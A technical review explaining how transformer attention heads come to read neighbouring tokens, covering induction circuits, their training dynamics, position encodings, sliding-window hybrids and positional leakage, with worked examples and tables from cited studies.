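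Conductance measures the importance of the hidden state at each position, which by the later layers can contain information from many earlier tokens. The rise with depth therefore does not mean that later heads attend more to neighbouring tokens. The model also computes its prediction from the hidden state at the last position, so the final layer's importance has to be concentrated there, however far back the information came from.

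## How heads that read the neighbouring token form during training

An untrained head attends to the preceding position about as much as to any other. The preference for that position develops during training, and researchers have tracked this most closely in the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that lets a network continue a pattern from earlier in the same sequence.

### How the induction circuit uses the neighbour's identity

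If B followed A earlier in a sequence and A comes up again, a network with an induction circuit predicts B. Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021 and 2022. Take the sequence 4 8 1 6 3 4, for which the circuit predicts 8:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Copy of the preceding token | none | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

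A previous-token head in the first attention block copies each token's predecessor into the hidden state, in different components from the token itself. The hidden state at the 8 then contains both the 8 and the 4 before it. In the second block, the induction head makes its query from the current token, the final 4, and its keys from the copies. Only position 2 has a copy of a 4, so the head attends there, reads the 8, and raises the probability that the next token is an 8.

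In the earlier method for reversing a string with a previous-token head, the network uses the same copies the other way round. It finds the current digit and reads its predecessor.

The adjacency score does not measure this kind of information. Suppose the vectors for different tokens are at right angles. The hidden state at position 2 contains an 8 in its token components, and the one at position 3 contains an 8 in its copy components. Cosine similarity compares each component only with the same component of the other vector, so the cosine is 0 for these neighbours and for every other neighbouring pair in the sequence. The only cosine above 0 is 0.71, between the two 4s at opposite ends of the sequence.

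Writing the copy into the same components as the token would raise the score only a little. Neighbouring hidden states would then share one token and have a cosine of 0.5, while the other cosines would stay near 0. Immediate neighbours count for so little in the score that row 20, for example, would have an expected score of only about 0.55. A layer can therefore score near chance even when every hidden state in it identifies the preceding token. Layer 1 of a NoPE network, by contrast, has a high score but no reliable information about the neighbour's identity.

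### The previous-token head forms last

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how the parts of the circuit develop in a network that has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. The network reads N pairs, each an item followed by its label. It then reads one of the items again and has to output that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the network cannot memorise the pairs.

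The position vectors are also random, but each label's position vector is its item's position vector with the two halves swapped. The first head can therefore learn a fixed relation that isn't tied to particular positions.

Muşat and colleagues prove that if all weights start at zero, training changes them only along 19 directions, however large the network is. In their experiments, three of these had clearly larger values than the rest at the end:

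- Copying: in the first layer, each label attends to the item directly before it.
- Matching: in the second layer, the final item attends to the label that carries a copy of the same item.
- Output: the network outputs the label that the second layer retrieves.

Training only these three parameters gave nearly the same learning curve, with slightly faster learning. For this reduced network, Muşat and colleagues prove that the output part always forms first, then matching, then copying, counting each part as formed once its parameter passes 1/2. The output part takes time proportional to N, the number of pairs, and the other two take time proportional to N², so doubling N makes the whole circuit take about four times as long to form.

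The order depends on what each part can gain from untrained attention. Suppose there are four pairs and the final item, at position 9, repeats the item of the fourth pair. With zero weights, the second layer returns the average of all nine vectors. The correct label makes up a ninth of this average, which helps prediction a little, so the network first learns to output the average. The gradient that drives this is proportional to 1/N.

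Attending to the correct label would now reduce the error further, but the second layer must first be able to recognise that label. The first layer is still averaging, so at the fourth label (position 8), the fourth item makes up an eighth of the average. Because of the causal mask, the averages at earlier labels don't contain that item. This small difference is enough to start the matching head, though the gradient is only proportional to 1/N². Once matching and output work, copying the previous token more sharply reduces the error a lot, so the previous-token head forms quickly.

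The head that reads the neighbouring token comes first in the network but forms last during training. Before training, it averages over the tokens that the causal mask allows, and this same averaging produces the adjacency pattern. The first layer's output is therefore already a weak mixture that includes the neighbouring token, and training replaces this mixture with a copy of that token.

The theorem about the order makes three strong assumptions: all input vectors are exactly orthogonal, each update uses the average over all possible sequences, and the final item always belongs to the last pair. The last assumption makes the trace unusually clear. If the final item belonged to the first pair, all four labels would contain it, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8. The experiments that found the three large parameters chose the final item's pair at random, so the finished circuit doesn't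 depend on this assumption, but the proved order might.

### Heads for lag 1 and lag 2

Some tasks require more than one preceding token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer transformers trained on sequences drawn from five symbols, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last two. These probabilities change from sequence to sequence, so the network has to estimate them from earlier occurrences of the same two symbols.

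Their theoretical construction gives each lag its own head in the first block. One copies the token at lag 1 and the other the token at lag 2, so the hidden state at position i becomes

(xᵢ, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂)

The head in the second block compares the last two tokens with the two tokens before each earlier position. A match on the more recent token adds β₁ to the attention score, and a match on the older one adds β₂. For example, if β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1, an earlier position gets a relative weight of e³, or about 20, for a full match, 7.4 for a match on the recent token only, 2.7 for the older token only and 1 for no match. The prediction is the weighted average of the tokens at these earlier positions. With very large values of β, the prediction would depend only on counts of exact matches, which are rare in short sequences.

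The trained networks developed the same arrangement. In an ordinary transformer with feed-forward and normalisation layers, for example, two first-block heads attended sharply to lag 1 and lag 2. In one version of the task, symbol pairs with the same recent symbol tend to have similar continuations. The learned β₁ was larger than β₂ in that version, so the network gave more weight to the nearer neighbour. D'Angelo and colleagues note that this weighting fits how they generated the sequences, but they did not prove that it is optimal.

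The position encoding in these networks works like the T5 bias, so they can easily represent a head that attends at a fixed lag. The paper reports the state of the heads after a million training steps, but not how they developed before then.

### What happens when the neighbour heads are removed

A causal network can read only the neighbour on the left. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens and have no causal mask. They trained attention-only diffusion models and causal models of the same design on web text. The models had one to three layers, with 16 heads per layer.

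Their test sequences consisted of 256 random tokens, repeated once. They hid some tokens in one copy, so the model could recover them only from the other. The induction score is how much the log-probability of the correct token increases compared with a sequence that has no repeat. The hidden tokens are in the second copy in the forward test and in the first copy in the reverse test.

One head in the first attention block attended from the hidden token to the token on its left, and another to the token on its right. To test whether the model uses these heads, Catruna and Radoi replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over sequences without repeats. These are the results for all six models they analysed, with scores and drops in nats (natural-log units):

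| Layers and run | Forward score | Reverse score | Drop without previous-token head | Drop without next-token head | Induction heads | Attention to the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, A | 3.59 | 3.70 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 4 | 0.25–0.42 |
| 2, B | 3.54 | 3.82 | 2.07 | 1.62 | 4 | 0.25–0.43 |
| 2, C | 3.88 | 3.84 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 4 | 0.34–0.56 |
| 3, A | 4.73 | 4.85 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 5 | 0.44–0.63 |
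| 3, B | 4.67 | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 | 4 | 0.56–0.70 |
| 3, C | 4.51 | 4.48 | 3.00 | 2.16 | 4 | 0.53–0.65 |

A drop of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times less likely. Removing a single neighbour head lowered every model's score by roughly 40% to 70%, while removing any other first-block head had a much smaller effect. In some models, the drops from removing each of the two neighbour heads separately add up to more than the whole score, because both removals disrupt the same later step.

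This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the head than a high previous-token score is. It also contrasts with Xu's language model, where removing any one previous-token head had little effect. Catruna and Radoi's models have one dominant head for each side, so less of the model can take over if that head is removed.

In a further test, the left neighbour of the hidden token matched a passage that supported token A, and the right neighbour matched another that supported token B. The models assigned A and B almost equal probabilities, with a log-probability difference between −0.01 and 0.32. When both neighbours supported A, the difference was between 2.1 and 2.8. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction toward B, and removing the next-token head shifted it toward A. Each head therefore carries information that can decide the answer by itself.

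The models also have weaker heads that read the tokens two places away. Removing one of these lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. Yet the score rose from 2.28 with one matching neighbour on each side to 4.29 with two on each side, compared with 0.03 with none. Longer matches added almost nothing.

All hidden positions have the same embedding, so the model can't use a hidden token's own embedding to search for a match. It has to form both the query at the hidden position and the key at the matching position from copies of the neighbouring tokens. In a causal model, the query comes from the current token, and only the key depends on a copy.

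One-layer models, whether diffusion or causal, never learned induction. In deeper models, the induction score rose abruptly after about 8,000 to 24,000 of the 250,000 training steps. This rise shows when the full circuit was in place, but the heads that read the neighbouring token could have formed earlier without affecting the score.

### What determines the timing

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the conditions under which induction heads appear in causal language models. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and also measured published models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave the models repeated random sequences and measured how much a head attends to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token.

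The number of weight updates before induction heads emerge is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the length reduces the number of updates by 35%, and doubling the number of sequences reduces it by 23%. But each update then uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens goes up in both cases. Model size made no significant difference. The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986.

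The formula may not transfer well to other training recipes. For Catruna and Radoi's settings, it predicts about 2,000 updates, but they observed 8,000 to 24,000. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, which could explain part of the gap because the formula has no term for the learning rate.

Longer sequences make induction form earlier in this study but later in the theory of Muşat and colleagues. The two results are compatible because length has several effects. Aoyama and colleagues note that longer sequences of ordinary text provide more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but also make the right token harder to find. Only the last effect remains in the item-label task, because the network is trained on one prediction per sequence, each added pair is a distractor, and the theory already averages every update over all possible sequences.

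Repeated pairs determine whether induction heads form at all. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained any, with length and batch size fixed, the heads became stronger or weaker but did not appear significantly earlier or later. They then controlled two properties of the repeats. Frequency is the share of tokens that complete a pattern "A B … A". Reliability is the probability that B comes next. Across 60 small models, the boundary between forming induction heads and not forming them was roughly

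reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to be about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, and about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9. Reliability matters more than frequency, since the heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although the number of completed repeats is the same.

Even frequent and reliable repeats were not enough by this measure if each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, though other measures showed partial induction in some of these cases. Networks seem to learn to read the neighbouring token when the training data make that useful for prediction.

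All of this concerns the second half of the circuit. If the order that Muşat and colleagues proved holds in language models, the previous-token head should become sharp at about the same time, but Aoyama and colleagues did not measure it.

### Slower growth without position encodings

The networks so far all receive explicit position information. In NoPE networks, as mentioned earlier, Gelberg and colleagues found a much weaker initial push toward previous-token attention than in rotary networks, with a gap that grows with depth. They measured it through a quantity called attention positional bias:

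bias = average over rows i of Σⱼ cᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The coefficients cᵢⱼ describe the pattern of interest and sum to zero in each row. For a diagonal head, which attends to the current token, the coefficient is 1 for the current position and −1/(i − 1) for each earlier one. The sum of the attention weights multiplied by these coefficients is the attention on the current token minus the average on the earlier ones. A row of five weights with 0.6 on the current token and 0.1 on each of the others gives 0.5, and uniform attention gives 0. Moving the coefficient of 1 to the preceding position gives a similar measure for previous-token heads.

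The gradient of this bias indicates how much a small change to the weights can alter it, and so how fast such a head can begin to form. In every layer, the NoPE gradients were far smaller for diagonal heads too.

If all the tokens in a sequence are identical, a NoPE network has uniform attention whatever its weights, so the sequence does not train its query and key matrices. A rotary network can still learn from the sequence because the rotation distinguishes the positions.

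For other sequences, Gelberg and colleagues prove that if the hidden states entering the first block differ only slightly, they also differ only slightly in every later block, so attention stays close to uniform and the gradients stay small. They argue that the premise holds because embeddings start with small random values. But their proof applies to hidden states after layer normalisation, which scales them up to length √d, and at that length the vectors of different random tokens are far apart. The premise therefore seems to fail for ordinary text, so the measured gradients are better evidence than the theorem.

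Keys in the first NoPE block contain no position information, and later blocks have to find the preceding position from small differences between running averages. This may be a simpler part of the cause, but it would not by itself explain why the gap grows with depth.

Their training results fit a slow start. They trained a model of about 500 million parameters for 16,000 steps and removed the rotary encoding at different points:

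| Encoding removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

Training without the encoding for the last 2,000 steps barely raised perplexity, so the model needed it mainly while learning. But Gelberg and colleagues did not track individual heads, so the connection between the perplexities and late-forming previous-token heads is indirect.

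### Head specialisation and the local learning coefficient

Attention scores reveal a new head only to researchers who already have a pattern in mind. The local learning coefficient is a more general way to detect changes during training. It measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

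V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. For a single weight w with a loss of w², the good settings span a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter around the minimum, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means a broader basin, which researchers interpret as a simpler solution.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies a version of this measure to individual heads in a two-layer attention-only language model. The model has two previous-token heads in the first block and two induction heads in the second. On computer code, one induction head's coefficient peaked several thousand steps after the other's, so the circuit does not appear all at once even in a network this small.

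For an algorithmic task, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in a one-layer network with two heads. Its input is a list of ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and a separator, and it has to output the list in increasing order. Training went through three stages:

1. In the first hundred steps, the network learned to sort, and the coefficient rose quickly.
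2. The loss and the coefficient levelled off. Both heads copied numbers, and the ranges they covered overlapped.
3. The heads divided the numbers into separate ranges, and the coefficient fell.

The coefficient also fell without weight decay, a training method that favours small weights, so the simplification does not depend on it. Much of the reorganisation happened after the network could already sort. Measurements made only before and after training, like the adjacency profiles, would not show such a sequence.

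Each number attends mostly to the next larger number in the list, wherever that number stands, so neither head reads the neighbouring position. Urdshals and Urdshals found that the typical gap between consecutive numbers in the sorted list influenced how the heads specialised. The order of the input does not affect the answer, so the network does not need to develop a previous-token head for this task.

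### When an algorithmic task depends on the last two tokens

Recurrences do give it a reason. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers with rotary encoding on number sequences in which a fixed rule calculates each number from the ones before it, such as

qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₂ (mod 127)

A network could predict the next number from the last two or from any others that determine the sequence. To find out which it uses, Chen and colleagues replaced the early part of each sequence with random numbers, so that only a short final stretch followed a rule. Networks that had learned two rules still predicted the next number correctly at least 98% of the time. In another version, a tag before each number specified the rule. When all the numbers were random, all four networks applied the rule to the two most recent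 numbers every time.

The attention maps alone would have been misleading, because the networks also attended to earlier numbers they did not need. One-layer networks passed the first test too, though they took much longer to learn. A single attention block with rotary encoding can therefore be enough to read the immediate neighbour.

When some numbers were hidden during training, the networks relied less on the last two. In the version with tags, half of these networks no longer followed the local rule consistently, even when every number was visible. Other networks, trained on a single rule, learned equivalent formulas for different gaps. If q₈ is missing, for example, a network can calculate q₉ as 2q₇ + q₆.

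Training does not favour near neighbours for their own sake either. If each number is the sum of the last three, it also equals

qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄ (mod 127)

This formula needs two numbers instead of three, but one of them is further back. When the shortcut reached only a short way back, networks learned it readily and struggled with the original rule. When it reached somewhat further back, they learned it first and the original rule later, and when it reached very far back, they learned the original rule without learning the shortcut first. Multiplying the loss on the first prediction, where the shortcut isn't yet available, by 40 made the networks learn the original rule even with a nearby shortcut. The lags that a network reads therefore depend on how many tokens it has to combine and which predictions the training emphasises.

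### Where neighbour reading begins

In all the induction circuits described here, neighbour reading starts in the first attention block, so the neighbour's identity is available from layer 1. This depends on explicit position information. Without it, a NoPE network cannot have a reliable previous-token head before the second block, or an induction head that uses its copies before the third. The six-layer networks of Zuo and colleagues have enough layers for both heads. Their adjacency scores do not establish whether such heads exist, since a copying head could form in the second block without much effect on the trained score of 0.98 there. Measuring previous-token scores for each block at several points in training would show whether and when a copying head forms.

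A previous-token head attends to the token directly before the current one and writes that token's vector to a separate part of the hidden state. In an untrained network, the queries and keys do not single out one position, and the neighbour's vector is mixed with those of all the other tokens so far. This mixture makes nearby hidden states similar, and in the item-label task it was enough for the matching head to start forming, but a later layer cannot reliably use it to identify the token directly before.

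## Networks with local layers or explicit position encodings

The adjacency pattern in the small NoPE networks comes from the causal mask alone, on prompts of at most 22 tokens. Current large models have other sources of order information. Many use rotary encoding, and others are hybrids that combine global attention layers with local layers that concentrate on recent tokens. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes a recent trend toward using rotary encoding in the local layers and NoPE in the global ones.

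Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has no position encoding in any layer. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers are of a recurrent type called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), in which the influence of older tokens fades. The other 24, every fourth layer and the last, are global NoPE layers. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the KDA layers but limits each query in the other 24 to 2,048 selected positions.

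Dawes and colleagues explain how the global NoPE layers of such hybrids get information about distance. A local layer makes nearby hidden states similar, the operations that follow mostly preserve this similarity, and the next global layer learns to use it during training.

### How a sliding window makes neighbours similar

A sliding-window layer lets each position attend only to itself and the w − 1 positions before it. In an untrained network, the weights within the window are nearly equal, so the output is roughly the average of the last w value vectors. With a window of four, position 10 averages the values at positions 7 to 10, and position 9 averages those at positions 6 to 9. The two averages share three of their four terms, and their cosine is 0.75. At lags of 2 and 3 the cosine is 0.5 and 0.25, and from lag 4 onward it is 0 because the windows no longer overlap.

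In general, two outputs d positions apart have w − d value vectors in common. If these vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, each shared one adds 1/w² to the dot product. Each output has a squared length of 1/w, so

c(d) = ((w − d)/w²) / (1/w) = 1 − d/w

up to lag w, and 0 beyond it. Neither position appears in the formula, so once the windows are full, the same lag gives the same cosine anywhere in the sequence. The ordinary causal average, with its cosine of √(j/i), has no such property:

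| Lag | Window of 128, any late position | Global attention, position 1,000 | Global attention, position 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.922 | 0.995 | 0.9994 |
| 64 | 0.500 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.992 |

Measurements on untrained networks agree with this. With a window of 128, the similarity profile of the first attention outputs kept its shape along a sequence of 8,192 tokens.

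The adjacency probability score would be higher for the global average than for the windowed layer, which is the wrong order for most purposes. In the windowed layer, only 127 of the 1,000 positions before position 1,001 have windows that overlap with its own. The similarities to the other 873 are unordered, so the expected row score is about 0.62. The global average would score 1, although its cosines hardly differ. On a 22-token reversal prompt, a window of 64 excludes nothing, so a local layer without rotary encoding is identical to ordinary causal attention.

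KDA has no fixed window. Dawes and colleagues approximate it as a running average in which each step multiplies the weight of all older values by a factor λ below 1. The output at position i therefore includes every value in the output at position i − d, with its weight multiplied by λᵈ, so the cosine between the two outputs is λᵈ. With λ = 0.9, the cosine is 0.90 at lag 1 and 0.35 at lag 10, again regardless of position. The real layer has a separate, content-dependent fading rate for each component, so the approximation describes its average behaviour at best.

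### From the local layer to the next layer's attention scores

Before a global layer can use this similarity, the network adds the local layer's output to the residual stream, normalises the sum and passes it through a feed-forward network. Dawes and colleagues measured how each operation changes the recency gap, c(1) − c(4,096), and the similarity floor, c(4,096), in a trained hybrid with a window of 128.

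Sliding-window attention raised the gap the most. Normalisation also raised it and lowered the floor, probably because its learned multipliers shrink the components in which all hidden states are alike. The feed-forward networks lowered the gap and raised the floor. Residual addition did too, in the sense that the sum had a smaller gap than the attention output alone. These effects largely cancelled, so the net change over a whole block was much smaller than the changes within it.

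Theory guarantees only that random feed-forward networks preserve the order of nonnegative similarities. A trained network could suppress or reverse that order, so the evidence that trained networks preserve it is empirical.

The last step depends on the query and key matrices. A head gives recent tokens higher scores when M, its combined query-key matrix, aligns with G(1) − G(L), the difference between the lagged cross-moment matrices at a short and a long lag. For example, if neighbouring hidden states are similar mainly in one component, a positive entry for that component in M gives nearer tokens higher scores, and a negative entry gives them lower ones. In the trained hybrid, the alignment was positive and fairly constant across the global layers.

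### How the two biases develop during training

Dawes and colleagues trained models with 120 million and 350 million parameters on 12 billion and 24 billion tokens of text. Sliding-window layers alternated with global NoPE layers, and the window ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The local layers had rotary position encoding in one set of models and none in another.

The bias in the hidden states was present before training. In the 350-million-parameter model with a window of 128, it grew early in training at the first, middle and last local layers (layers 1, 13 and 23). It later weakened somewhat but stayed above its starting level. It was larger in deeper layers.

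The bias in the global layers' attention scores was instead close to zero at the start, appeared early in training and then levelled off. After the first few layers, it was about the same at every depth. This order fits the proposed mechanism, since the similarity exists before M has been trained to use it.

On random tokens, the similarity bias was again present at the start and grew with training and depth, so the statistics of language don't explain the result. The bias still appeared in the attention scores, especially with small windows, but less consistently than on text.

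Smaller windows produced larger recency gaps, which the formula 1 − d/w alone does not predict. It gives a gap of 0.98 for a window of 64 and almost exactly 1 for a window of 4,096. The residual connection may explain the difference. An average over w vectors has a length proportional to 1/√w, so a wide window adds little to each token's own embedding. If one value vector is eight times as long as an embedding, the gap at layer 1 is

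(64/w)(1 − 1/w) / (1 + 64/w)

or 0.49 for a window of 64 but only 0.015 for one of 4,096.

Models with smaller windows also predicted text better, despite using less computation. When the local layers had no rotary encoding, training failed altogether with the larger windows, and the heads' preferences for near or distant tokens varied widely in both directions. This suggests that the models need a strong similarity bias, but it isn't proof, because changing the window also changes which tokens a local layer can combine.

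### Relative position without absolute position

Puvvada and colleagues probed similar hybrids in *SWAN-GPT* (2025). According to Dawes and colleagues, these probes could predict absolute position in models with only global NoPE layers, but not in models that combined these layers with sliding windows.

The moving average may explain this. Once the window is full, an average of 128 tokens at position 1,000 has the same number of terms and the same expected length as one at position 5,000, so it doesn't indicate how far away the start of the sequence is. If the windows of two averages overlap, though, comparing the averages still shows how far apart they are.

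The global layers of a hybrid could in principle still count positions from a marked start token, as a NoPE network can, so the probe result suggests that training did not develop a readable count. The model may have little use for one because the local layers already provide relative position.

### Why the trend differs from that in small NoPE networks

Training strengthened the similarity bias in these hybrids, most of all in deep layers, but it lowered the adjacency scores of Zuo and colleagues' networks, especially in late layers. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

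| | Zuo and colleagues | Dawes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of pairs in order, for each prompt | Difference between average cosines at two lags |
| Training data | Digit tasks | Text |
| Architecture | Six global NoPE layers | Alternating local and global layers |
| Parameters | 10.6 million | 120 million and 350 million |
| Sequence length | At most 22 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

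The choice of measure alone could produce opposite trends from the same hidden states. Suppose that before training, a position has cosines of 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 with the four positions before it, starting from the nearest. All 6 pairs of cosines are in order, and the nearest and farthest differ by 0.03. If training changes the cosines to 0.50, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, that difference grows to 0.30, but only 4 of the 6 pairs are still in order. The adjacency score also starts so close to 1 that it can hardly rise.

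The most recent tokens are usually the most useful for predicting text, whereas a network that reverses a string has to use tokens further back for each successive digit. Within text, Rahimi and colleagues found a stronger recency bias for function words, such as "the", than for content words.

Hybrids also have local layers at every depth, each of which makes neighbouring tokens' representations similar again, whereas every layer in a NoPE network averages over the whole prefix. One could test which difference matters most by training a hybrid on reversal and a pure NoPE model on text, then applying both measures to each.

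The early part of the small-network result seems to extend to a larger NoPE model. In *Behind RoPE* (2025), an earlier paper by the group that proved the theorem about layer normalisation, Kim, Liu and colleagues trained a 22-layer NoPE model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. They measured dot products between positions in the first 50 tokens of 1,000 texts. After the first attention operation and the normalisation that follows it, the products rose toward the diagonal, as in an untrained network.

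The feed-forward network then reversed this order, and the next normalisation restored it. Kim and colleagues could not explain why. Normalisation mainly rescales each vector, so the feed-forward network probably changed the lengths of the hidden states more than their directions. If so, cosine similarity would have shown the same order throughout.

In the second block, the trained attention scores favoured nearby tokens much more strongly than the scores in a simulation without learned weights. The learned query and key matrices therefore amplified the order information from the mask, much as they do with order information from local layers in a hybrid.

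### The causal mask in rotary networks

Rotary encoding makes an attention score depend on the distance between two tokens if the queries and keys contain no position information before rotation. With a causal mask, that condition can fail from the second block onward, because hidden states at different positions then contain averages over different numbers of tokens.

Kim and colleagues showed this in a simulated rotary network without learned weights. They averaged the scores at each lag and subtracted that average, which would leave nothing if only distance mattered. From the second block on, a pattern remained, but it disappeared when they removed the mask. They found similar patterns in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B on texts of 1,024 tokens. The remaining variation was within about 1 of zero, while the total scores were within about 10 of zero, so the effect is modest but not negligible.

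Wu and colleagues analysed a simplified rotary network in which queries and keys each have two components. Within one layer, attention falls with the square of the distance, though more weakly than under an explicit distance penalty. Over several layers, the causal mask increases the influence of early tokens, which counteracts this decay.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position leaks into the attention of rotary models. They first fitted a regression that predicts a head's attention from the lag alone, with one free value for each lag. They then added the two positions i and j as predictors. The leakage is the improvement in R²:

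ΔR² = R²(lag, i, j) − R²(lag)

If the lag explains 60% of the variation and adding the positions raises this to 65%, the leakage is 0.05. Averaged over heads, the leakage was between 0.014 and 0.018 in the three main models. It was 0.25 to 0.31 at the first five positions and fell quickly after that. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was about the same on text and on random tokens.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the leakage to two sources. One is the softmax denominator. Even if every score is a function f of distance, the attention weight is

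exp(f(i − j)) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ sums exp(f) over all the positions that i can attend to. Suppose the exponentials are 1 for the current token, 0.5 for the preceding one and half as much again for each step further back. The preceding token gets a weight of 0.33 at position 2 and 0.254 at position 6, and the weight approaches 0.25 later on. The denominator therefore reveals position mainly near the start.

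The other source is position information in the hidden states, which Ruscio and colleagues trace partly to the first token. Under a causal mask, the first position attends only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on its own token. Inputs to Llama and Mistral always start with the same special token, so this hidden state gives later positions a fixed reference point. In Llama-3.2-3B, its norm is also about 14 times the typical norm at other positions.

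### Layer profiles of the leakage

To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models. Every position then sums over the same number of tokens, so they attribute the remaining leakage to the hidden states. The residual-stream share is the remaining leakage divided by the original:

| Model | Share in individual layers | Mean of the layers | Share for the whole model |
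|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.15 to 0.30, no trend | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 to 0.70, no trend | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | About 0.50 in the first block, 0.85 to 0.90 by the 26th | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The last column is inconsistent with the others. A whole model's share is the average of its layers' shares, weighted by each layer's leakage, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The reported figure is lower in all three models. Either the two sets of figures come from different data or calculations, or one of them is wrong, so the exact profiles are uncertain.

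Dividing the leakage between two sources also assumes that their effects add, which Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true. Removing the causal mask changes the hidden states as well as the denominator, and the models were never trained without the mask. In Llama, removing it raised leakage at the sixth to twelfth positions from 0.080 to 0.090, which would give the mask a negative share there, although the difference may be noise.

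It is also not certain what the regression predicts. The definition uses attention scores before the softmax, but the softmax denominator affects only the weights after it. Removing the mask cannot change the scores in the first block, because they depend only on the embeddings and the rotation. If the regression used scores, the share there would be 1, but Mistral's is about 0.5, so the measurements probably used attention weights.

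Mistral-7B-v0.3 doesn't use sliding-window attention, to which Ruscio and colleagues attribute its rising profile. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes the model as version 0.2 with a larger vocabulary, and Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2* lists the absence of sliding windows among the changes made in version 0.2. Version 0.1 had a 4,096-token window, according to haili-tian's *sliding_window is null?*, but even that would have had no effect on the 256-token inputs. The rise therefore needs another explanation, and it provides little evidence about the hybrids of Dawes and colleagues.

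The evidence for the first token's role comes from an intervention on Llama-3.2-3B with the mask removed. Replacing the start token's embedding with a random token's embedding lowered leakage at the first five positions from 0.115 to 0.068, or by about 40%. But without the mask, the first position attends to the whole sequence, so its hidden state no longer depends only on its own token. The test therefore shows that the start token matters, but not that it works through the isolated sequence of states that the theory describes.

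### Mixing neighbouring hidden states directly

A network can also combine neighbouring tokens without attention. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced Canon layers, which add a weighted sum of the last four hidden states to the current one:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

The symbol ⊙ means that each component has its own weight. At the 3 in "rev(1234)=", a Canon layer mixes in the vectors at the 2, the 1 and the opening bracket. This makes the neighbour's identity available in the first block, even in a NoPE network, where attention alone cannot reliably provide it. In the full version, each transformer block has Canon layers before and inside both attention and the feed-forward network.

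The separate weights help distinguish a token one step back from the same token two steps back. Allen-Zhu reports that using a single number for each distance, such as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, can lower performance. Yet with orthogonal embeddings, those numbers would produce a clear adjacency pattern, with cosines of 0.41, 0.20 and 0.08 at lags 1, 2 and 3. Weights with random signs in each component would produce cosines near 0, because the copies of a token at different distances would be nearly orthogonal. Even fixed random weights improved performance notably. A mixture that makes neighbouring tokens similar is therefore not necessarily the best at preserving which neighbour is at which distance.

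Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers on synthetic reasoning tasks in transformers with 8 or 12 layers. In the main test of reasoning depth, a prompt of up to 2,048 tokens lists in scrambled order which item follows which, and the network has to find the item k steps after a given one without writing out the intermediate steps. NoPE networks had close to zero accuracy. With Canon layers at all four points, they matched rotary networks that also had Canon layers, and slightly exceeded them on this task. They remained weaker than those rotary networks at recognising the structure of long sequences generated by a grammar. NoPE networks with Canon layers also clearly outperformed NoPE networks with ALiBi's distance penalty.

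Plain NoPE networks fail on the reasoning tasks, although they succeed at reversing 16 digits. The reasoning tasks are harder, but their prompts are also much longer, which makes it harder to resolve token order from the causal mask. Canon layers, like sliding windows, avoid this problem by mixing tokens over a fixed distance.

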